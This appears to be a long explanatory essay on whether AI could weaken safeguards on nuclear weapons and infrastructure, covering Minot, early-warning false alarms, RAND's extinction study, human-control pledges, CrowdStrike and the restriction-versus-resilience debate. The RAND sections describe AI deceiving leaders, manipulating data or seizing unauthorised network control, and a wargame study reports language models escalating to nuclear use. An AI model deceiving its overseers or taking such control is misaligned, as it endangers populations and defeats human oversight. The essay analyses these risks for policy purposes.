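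On 29 August 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota prepared 12 cruise missiles for a flight to Louisiana, because the Air Force was retiring them. All 12 should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear ones. The crew that collected the missiles worked from an outdated schedule and skipped the check that would have revealed the mistake. The crews that towed and loaded them missed it too, and the bomber's navigator inspected only the side with the dummies. The bomber stood overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Louisiana. About 36 hours passed before anybody realised that the warheads had left their bunker.

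The Air Force said the public was never in danger. Coded locks prevent a weapon's use but do not stop someone from moving it. The safeguards on movement were mostly procedures. At Minot, vetted people working in teams skipped them one after another, though nobody was trying to deceive them, each apparently assuming that somebody else had looked. An intruder who could alter a schedule would have needed the same lapses to get the same result.

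### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver called the central problem of nuclear command the "always/never dilemma". Leaders want weapons that always work when they give a valid order and never work otherwise. Each extra lock or approval helps prevent accidental or unauthorized use, but it also adds something that could fail, or that an enemy could destroy, during a real attack.

A nuclear force cannot default to shutting down when something goes wrong, as a chemical plant can, because governments believe an enemy who expected the weapons to fail might be more willing to attack. Governments have therefore sometimes loosened the controls. President Eisenhower authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack made it impossible to reach him. Scott Sagan found that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers in Montana rushed the first Minuteman missiles into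 service and worked around a safeguard meant to stop one crew from launching alone. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said the Air Force later set the Minuteman unlock code to eight zeros so that the code could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code.

AI could add to the pressure to loosen access controls on nuclear weapons, even without bypassing them. The Federation of American Scientists warns that AI may help an attacker find weapons that a country thought were hidden. A government that feared losing its missiles in a first strike might weaken its own safeguards by giving more officers the authority to fire or by automating part of its response.

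### What little is known about other countries

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and most publish far less about them than the United States does. Britain has said that its submarines do not need a code from shore to fire, since an enemy might destroy whoever was supposed to send it. Britain relies instead on the crew's discipline and the rules on board to prevent an unauthorized launch. Pakistan says that it has its own coded locks, which outsiders cannot inspect. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

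In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, currently Xi Jinping, can authorize a nuclear launch, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). The essay also cites a study which found that none of the more than 9,000 AI-related requests the Chinese military had published to suppliers concerned nuclear decisions. This is only mildly reassuring, because a military is unlikely to publicize its most secret projects.

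Two other countries have leaned towards automation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on a launch order if an attack killed the leadership. Former officials have said that a small crew in a bunker would still have made the final decision. Russia reportedly keeps a version of the system. North Korea passed a law in 2022 under which its forces would strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its nuclear command. Outsiders do not know whether North Korea has built an automated system to do this.

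### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

The most direct study of whether AI could get past nuclear safeguards is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by RAND, an American research organisation that helped shape Cold War nuclear strategy. In it, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they examined whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

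RAND examined three kinds of catastrophe: nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* lists three ways RAND thought AI might cause nuclear war. A government could deliberately put AI into the decision chain. AI could deceive the people in charge, either by giving them false beliefs about an enemy or by manipulating technical data. AI could also take unauthorised control through computer networks if safeguards were weak at some future time. These correspond closely to the delegated, human and outside routes.

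On nuclear weapons, the researchers concluded that "we could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints" and cause extinction. They could not rule out extinction through disease, and they judged that mass production of powerful greenhouse gases could pose an extinction threat, though AI's role was unclear. In any of the three scenarios, an AI would need to aim for extinction, control key physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and be able to keep going without human maintenance. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to.

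The nuclear finding depends mainly on the number of warheads rather than on existing access controls. In Scientific American, Vermeer reasons that even an AI that could fire all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and too widely spread. The warheads could not irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would put up less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Because this argument assumes that every access control has already failed, it can't be evidence that the controls work.

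### Replies to RAND

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, makes a similar point. According to the reply, RAND considers two of the three nuclear pathways in its report, deception of leaders and unauthorised control, to be serious risks, and declines to call them existential only because it thinks a single nuclear winter would probably not kill everyone.

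The reply's main objection is that an AI wouldn't need to kill everyone to take over, and once in control it could cause extinction by any means it chose. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The example shows that forcing a surrender may require killing few people, but Germany already had bombers and an army advancing on the ground. An AI that wanted to threaten cities with nuclear weapons would first have to obtain some, which access controls are meant to prevent.

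A commenter below the reply defended RAND's narrow question, saying the researchers had chosen it deliberately and weren't trying to reassure people about nuclear war. That seems fair, and Vermeer does call an AI-initiated nuclear war "cataclysmic". But then extinction is the wrong test for deciding how much protection to demand. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that famine after a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and after one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. These figures depend heavily on how much soot burning cities would produce, which scientists dispute, but even a small fraction of the lower figure would be among the worst disasters in history.

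A comment on the forum essay *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* argues that, in addition to the deaths it caused, a war that wrecked the nuclear powers could disrupt international cooperation and lead to the release of other weapons, such as biological ones. On that view, most of the extinction risk from nuclear war is indirect, and asking only whether the warheads themselves could kill everyone overlooks that risk.

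### What people caught in three false alarms

Deceiving leaders, one of RAND's pathways, does not require obtaining a code or breaking a lock. If a president gives a valid order because of a false warning, the command centre will authenticate it and two officers will carry it out. The safeguards against this are the people who judge warnings, and they have been tested in practice.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the main American warning centre and other command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off. Staff checked the satellites and radar stations directly and found that they had detected nothing. Data from a training exercise had got into the live system. On 3 June 1980 the screens showed missiles again, but the number kept changing and different command posts saw different figures. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors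 had detected no missiles. A faulty computer chip had caused the false alarm.

The Soviet case depended more on one person. On 26 September 1983, a new satellite system reported one American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, distrusted the new system, and had no confirmation from ground radar. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket exhaust. Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide on any response, so historians differ on how close the world came to war.

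A calculation with invented figures shows why a second source matters so much. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and a warning system never misses one but gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days. When it sounds, the chance that the attack is real is only about 1 per cent. If a second, independent system with the same error rate sounds on the same day, the chance rises to about 91 per cent. If the second system does not sound, there is no attack. The staff in 1979 and 1980 relied on the same logic.

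Suppose an AI combines both systems into one assessment for the commander. If the AI makes a mistake, or an intruder has tampered with it, the commander sees what looks like agreement between two sources and may believe an alarm that deserves little more than 1 per cent confidence. This is a common-cause failure in the information people use to decide. The remedy is to give somebody direct access to the original sensors and enough time to check them.

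AI could also be good at spotting false alarms. A program that noticed the inconsistent missile counts in 1980 might have exposed the error sooner. But it is hard to know how such a program would respond to a fault that nobody had foreseen. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, point out that there are fortunately few records of warning-system failures to train on. Developers would have to simulate other failures, and they would need to anticipate causes as unusual as the sunlight reflected off clouds that set off a Soviet false alarm in 1983.

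We can't judge from the three cases how reliable human judgement is, because a false alarm that people had failed to catch might have ended in war. The cases do suggest that operators distrusted a machine when they had a reason to. A more accurate system would give them fewer reasons for distrust, and the automation bias studies suggest they would then check it less well.

### AI as an adviser

AI Frontiers argues that leaders will never give up the decision to use nuclear weapons or blindly follow a machine's advice on it. Politicians rarely lack confidence in their own judgement, and authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to share power. This argument is persuasive about the decision itself, but less so about the stage before it, when aides and officers decide what the leader will see and may use AI to do so.

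Language models have shown worrying tendencies in simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study from King's College London, models played the leaders of rival states. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The models usually treated total annihilation, rather than the first use of a nuclear weapon, as the line not to cross. The study can't establish why, but the models may have learned from Cold War writing that treats small nuclear weapons as usable, or they may lack human fear. No government is known to give a model a leader's role, and a model may play more boldly in a game than it would advise in a real crisis. Still, a staff officer who asked such a model for options might get a list that made nuclear use look more ordinary than it should.

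Specialists disagree about how dangerous AI decision support is. In 2021 Hruby and Miller considered it relatively low risk and probably stabilising, and reserved their strongest warning for automatic retaliation. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 people from government, industry and research, who concluded that decision support could present extreme risks. The two judgements may concern different tools, because "AI" in 2021 mostly meant programs that sorted data, while language models can now generate arguments for a course of action.

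Speed was the roundtable panellists' most consistent worry. One said that delay can calm a crisis, because slow human channels leave time for diplomacy and second thoughts. AI Frontiers puts the traditional time for verifying an attack and weighing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes, and argues that manoeuvring missiles guided with the help of AI could cut that to under ten minutes. This is probably too pessimistic for countries whose satellites can detect the launch. But if warning times shrink, leaders will depend more on software to interpret the warning, and have less time to question it.

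### Promises of human control

In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made a similar joint declaration that year.

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and agreed on keeping "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. It is a political statement, not a treaty, and it doesn't define human control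 or let either side check what software the other has installed.

Congress put something similar into law the next month. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act, says it is US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* calls this the country's first policy on AI in nuclear command. Encode is an advocacy group that helped develop the provision. Its claim overlooks the 2022 review, although an act of Congress is harder to replace than one administration's review. The section states a policy but contains no prohibition, penalty or duty to report. AI Frontiers lists it and the Biden–Xi statement among laws and agreements that prohibit fully autonomous nuclear decisions, which is a stronger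 description than either text supports.

Section 1638 also leaves a gap on the human route, because it protects human action in *carrying out* a president's decision but not in *informing* it, which the 2022 review included. An AI could write a misleading summary for the president without violating that principle, as long as people carried out the resulting decision, although the section's general aim of protecting nuclear safeguards might still count against it.

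Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached a new understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made by AI, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). The understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control", since even an officer who approves a target in two seconds is involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

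Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but have yet to renounce it formally. The wider framework of nuclear agreements has meanwhile shrunk. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House still sees more room for agreement on AI than on most nuclear questions, and argues that militaries adopt new technology slowly enough for rules made now to stay useful.

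The Federation of American Scientists recommends limits that go beyond a ban on AI launch authority. It says developers and officers should test people and AI as a team, including with false alarms and deliberate manipulation. Tools approved for low-risk work such as maintenance should need a new review, more tests and fresh permission before anyone uses them closer to a launch decision. A second Federation report, *Converging Risks* (2026), adds independent review and detailed logs for systems connected to nuclear operations. These proposals come from expert discussion, and nobody has measured how much they would reduce the danger. But they cover the software used to tell a president whether missiles are on the way, which a promise about who gives the launch order can leave out.

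## Many sites at once, and whether safeguards can replace limits on AI models

Governments can put armed guards around every nuclear warhead because there are only about 12,000 of them. Power and water come from far more places. The United States alone has roughly 50,000 community water systems, and each owner plans its safeguards around its own site. A waterworks trains enough staff to run its pumps by hand, and a power company employs enough crews for the faults it normally sees. If one site fails, these arrangements usually limit the harm and neighbours can send help, but they may not be enough if hundreds of sites fail in the same week.

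### Ten breaches or a thousand

Suppose 1,000 waterworks each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious breach in a given year, and the breaches are independent. Intruders will breach 10 of them in an average year, and between 7 and 13 in about three years out of four. They will breach 20 or more in about one year out of 300. The chance of 50 or more in any given year is below one in a billion billion.

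Now suppose that all 1,000 sites use the same remote-access service, and the only risk is a 1 per cent chance each year that intruders take over the service and use it to breach every site. The average is still ten breaches a year, but in 99 years out of 100 no site is breached, and in the other year all 1,000 are breached together. This is the same kind of common-cause failure that can disable two safety channels in one plant, but it affects sites across a whole country.

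A shared failure also leaves people without water for longer than separate breaches do, even when the average number of breaches a year is the same. Suppose the available crews can restore 20 sites a day. If ten sites are breached separately in a year, each can be restored within a day, and the total loss is about 10 site-days of service. If a shared failure affects 1,000 sites at once, the same crews need 50 days, and the average site waits about 25. That comes to roughly 25,000 site-days, or 250 a year when spread over a century, which is 25 times the loss from separate breaches.

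A shared service may still be sensible, since specialists can probably run it better than 1,000 small owners could run their own. But with these invented figures, it would have to be about 25 times as reliable as a typical owner's system to reduce the total loss of service. More crews would lower that requirement.

An attacker can also hit many sites that share no supplier by using one method against every site with the same weakness. Most control systems under NERC's rules are in the low-impact group. NERC warned in 2019 that a coordinated attack on many low-impact assets could affect a whole interconnection, one of the large synchronised grids that cover North America, according to Utility Dive. The new low-impact standard in FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) responds to that danger. Poland's grid would have stayed stable even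 if it had lost all 30 wind and solar farms that intruders attacked in December 2025, but any grid can lose only so many generators before the harm rises sharply.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike makes security software that watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024, an update to this shared safeguard crashed the Windows computers that received it, though nobody had attacked the company. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) explains that the crash happened because the update contained 21 data fields and the software expected 20.

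The update crashed machines that were online during a 78-minute period, according to SC Media (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some factories and ports closed briefly. CBS News' *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online* cites an estimate that the largest American companies lost more than $5 billion.

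The most detailed measurements come from hospitals. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) used an internet scanning system they had built to detect ransomware attacks. Immediately after the update, they detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34 per cent. At least 239 of the affected services were directly involved in patient care, including systems for viewing medical scans and monitoring unborn babies. The internet scans can't show whether any patient was harmed or whether CrowdStrike caused every disruption.

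About 58 per cent of the hospital services that Tully and colleagues timed came back within six hours, but 8 per cent took more than two days. Staff had to go to each crashed computer and repair it by hand. Delta, the hardest-hit airline, did not return to normal until 25 July, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike CEO Kurtz*. CrowdStrike said that more than 97 per cent of the Windows machines running its software were online by 24 July, and about 99 per cent by 29 July. Those percentages include any machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines back in service may have been lower.

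Recovery was easier because the supplier quickly admitted the fault and explained how to fix it, and because the electricity and telephones still worked. An attacker would try to hide the cause and might strike again during the repairs. But the update crashed ordinary Windows computers, not the controllers that run pumps and circuit breakers, so the outage is weak evidence about what a shared failure would do to physical equipment.

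CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages. If the faulty update had gone first to 1 per cent of the machines it eventually crashed, the company could have stopped the release after 85,000 failures instead of 8.5 million. Staging doesn't help with a defect that stays hidden until everyone has the update, whether that happens by accident or because someone designed it that way.

### Links that AI could add

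An AI supplier could become a shared component of the same kind. Thapa and colleagues warn that tampering with one model, document collection or update channel could affect every operator that relies on it. Suppose 200 utilities used the control-room assistant described earlier, and every copy ran on the same model. After a bad update, the assistant might recommend the same unsafe switching to all of them during a single heatwave. An operator who phoned a neighbouring utility for a second opinion would get the same wrong advice and take it as confirmation.

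Owners may not know that they share a model, because products from different companies can be built on the same one. Thapa and colleagues say that tools for listing an AI product's components are still immature. They also warn that nearby AI protection systems can react to each other's actions and make a disturbance worse.

These links are plausible but mostly undemonstrated. Only 23 of the 226 sources in the review dealt with failures spreading between systems, and the researchers call the evidence sparse. The risk from a shared model also depends on what owners let it do. If 200 assistants that only summarise alarms failed at once, operators would read the alarms themselves. If the assistants could change voltage settings, the same fault could cause 200 simultaneous disturbances. A supplier can also correct a shared model for everyone at once, which is much faster than waiting for 200 utilities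 to correct their own.

AI also links the risks at different sites through the attackers. A human team can handle only so many intrusions at once, and the shortage of specialists in industrial equipment has kept that number low. Someone with enough computing power can run many copies of a model against many sites on the same night. Assuming that attacks on different sites are independent is therefore a poor guide to the future, even if the sites' owners share nothing.

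### A hundred times more common, ten times more damaging

Lee wrote in a 2023 essay in Understanding AI that even if AI made attacks on infrastructure 100 times more common and 10 times more damaging, they would "still be a nuisance rather than an existential threat". Lee's baseline was three attacks in 15 years: the worm in Iran, the Ukrainian blackout and the ransomware at Colonial Pipeline.

Three attacks in 15 years is one every five years, so 100 times as many would be 20 a year. If a third of them hit power grids, as in Lee's list, there would be about seven large blackouts a year. Lee says the Ukrainian blackout affected about 200,000 people, so an attack ten times as damaging might leave 2 million people without power for several hours. The Iberian blackout caused an estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain, or about 3.5 per million people. At that rate, seven such blackouts a year would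 kill around 50 people, probably fewer, because the Iberian outage lasted longer than the Ukrainian one.

Fuel supplies would suffer more. Colonial's pipeline was shut for five days, so a closure ten times as long would last 50 days. Seven of those a year would keep a major pipeline shut for 350 days. That is more than a "nuisance", although Lee is right that it falls far short of extinction.

The estimate also assumes that attacks happen one at a time. Crews would have more than two weeks to recover from each of twenty attacks spread evenly over a year, but if all twenty happened on one day, the affected sites would need the same crews and spare parts at once.

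The argument also depends on past attackers being typical. Lee's list probably consists of two government operations and one ransom attack by criminals. Governments may hold back for fear of retaliation, and a ransom gang gains nothing from a long blackout. Lee expects terrorists, criminals, bored teenagers and foreign governments to have hostile AI systems, and some of them might want to do as much damage as possible. But hostility doesn't guarantee a worse attack. Russia was already backing an armed conflict in eastern Ukraine in 2015, and that year's blackout still lasted only hours.

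### Crews, spare transformers and backup power

The Ukrainian crews restored power within about six hours because the equipment was intact and they could close the switches by hand. With ten times as many customers cut off and no extra crews, the last customers might have waited 60 hours. If the attackers had destroyed large transformers, which raise the voltage for long-distance lines and lower it again for cities, closing switches alone would not have restored power.

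Replacing a large transformer takes years. In mid-2025 the average wait in the United States was 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid, according to figures in Power Magazine. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints as lead times extend* (2026) reports waits of up to four years for high-capacity units. Demand from data centres, including those that run AI, contributes to the delays. GAO's *DOE Could Better Support Industry Efforts to Ensure Adequate Transformer Reserves* (2023) found that the cost of buying and moving transformers keeps some utilities from holding spares.

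Utilities can save money by sharing spare transformers, but only if failures are independent. For 1,000 transformers that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, a shared stock of 20 spares would be enough in more than 99 years out of 100. An attack that destroyed 100 would leave 80 without a replacement for two years or more. Grids have some spare capacity and can send power by other routes, so this would not necessarily mean a two-year blackout. The attackers in Ukraine and Poland did not destroy any large transformers. To destroy many, attackers would have to defeat the protection at each one, which would be much harder if that protection included devices that cannot receive commands.

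Backup generators are meant to cover the wait, but they work best in short emergencies. At the failure rates that US nuclear plants recorded, a generator has about a 13 per cent chance of failing to start or breaking down within a week. Hospitals and waterworks may not maintain theirs as well. Generators also need fuel deliveries, so an attack that stopped both electricity and a fuel pipeline would weaken the backup too.

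### Resilience or restriction

If safeguards at individual sites can't reliably limit the total harm, governments could try to keep the most capable AI models away from attackers. Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praised Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* and asked what would follow if it were wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Thompson considers AI abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee. Thompson says this could compel governments to create "extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products judged too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that he is vague about what the regulations would be.

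Their own objection is mainly practical. Controls on nuclear weapons work tolerably well because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck. The main techniques are widely known, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by "at most a few months". A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would therefore have to impose increasingly strict controls, from restricting open-weight models to licensing paid access and perhaps approving every release.

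They would rather spend the effort on resilience, through AI-assisted security tests for hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and rewards for people who report flaws in more than just technology companies' products. As a precedent, they cite automatic tools that have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools were available for anyone to download and became a core part of defence. The precedent is weaker for industrial equipment, because finding a flaw helps a defender only if the owner can repair it, and many controllers go months without an update.

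Kapoor and Narayanan admit that their case has weak points. They say hospitals and power grids are among the under-defended systems that "will be at real risk", and that governments have done little about it. Resilience requires legislators, agencies and thousands of owners to act together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a handful of companies. They mention the Defense Production Act, which gives the president wide powers over industry, as a tempting way to do this.

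The president had already used the same law to support resilience in April 2026, when the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026) called US capacity to produce transformers and other grid equipment "dangerously limited" and authorised the energy secretary to pay for more. Governments can evidently also take extraordinary measures to strengthen infrastructure, although new factories will take time to shorten the wait for transformers.

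Kapoor and Narayanan also call restriction brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. In the example of the 1,000 waterworks, every site shares the limit on AI models as a safeguard, so one capable model that anybody can download removes it for all of them at once. Defences at separate sites should fail independently, but they may be less independent than they look because owners often buy the same defence from the same company, as CrowdStrike's customers had.

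In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner takes a position between the two. She accepts that AI could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure, that some people will try, and that a single success could be catastrophic. But she argues that the cost of reproducing an ability falls quickly after someone first achieves it, so a lasting ban would have to cover more and more people and would still fail. She proposes using the time between the first dangerous model and its widely available equivalents, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare. Short release delays and better forecasts of what models will soon be able to do would both lengthen this buffer.

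### What a delay buys

The disagreement is partly about how long the buffer lasts. Kapoor and Narayanan put it at a few months, close to the AI Security Institute's July 2026 estimate that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months. Toner writes that an ability that needed a world-class computing cluster often takes a couple of years to run on a high-end gaming chip. These figures are compatible because a downloadable model may still need expensive servers. A government or a well-funded gang would wait months, while a person working alone at home might wait longer.

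A company's own decision to hold back a model can last even less time. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release and gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, though with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

How fast owners can harden their sites depends on what they have to change:

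| Change | Time |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones | 4 to 7 months |
| CrowdStrike introduces staged updates after its outage | Less than 3 weeks |
| New rule for low-impact grid systems, from recommendation to approval | 41 months |
| Delivery of a large power transformer | About 2½ years on average; up to 4 years for some |

The grid rule took a long time to adopt but was not expensive. A NERC review recommended the new controls in October 2022, NERC submitted them for approval in December 2024, and FERC approved them in March 2026. Drafting, consultation and review took up most of that time. FERC estimates the cost at about $34,000 for each small company, which it does not consider significant. Two members of the public objected that the standard requires owners to detect malicious traffic but sets no deadline for dealing with it. FERC left that issue to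 later work.

A few months is long enough for a waterworks to take its controllers off the internet, replace weak passwords and practise running its pumps by hand. Introducing a new grid standard or building up a stock of transformers takes much longer, so governments would have to start before anyone builds the model they are worried about. Toner concedes that the buffer may prove too short, or infrastructure too hard to overhaul, to prevent catastrophic attacks.

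The three positions are closer on short delays than their labels suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time, and that restricting access might help in the short run. The positions differ more on what to do if hardening falls behind, where Thompson's reasoning points towards holding models back for longer, while Kapoor, Narayanan and Toner would push harder on defences. Hardening is slow, which supports Thompson's worry, but open models catch up within a few months, which weakens the case for his remedy. A delay would most help owners who already have a list of quick repairs and the staff to make them. A small waterworks with no security team would need outside help during those months, which a limit on AI models does not provide.
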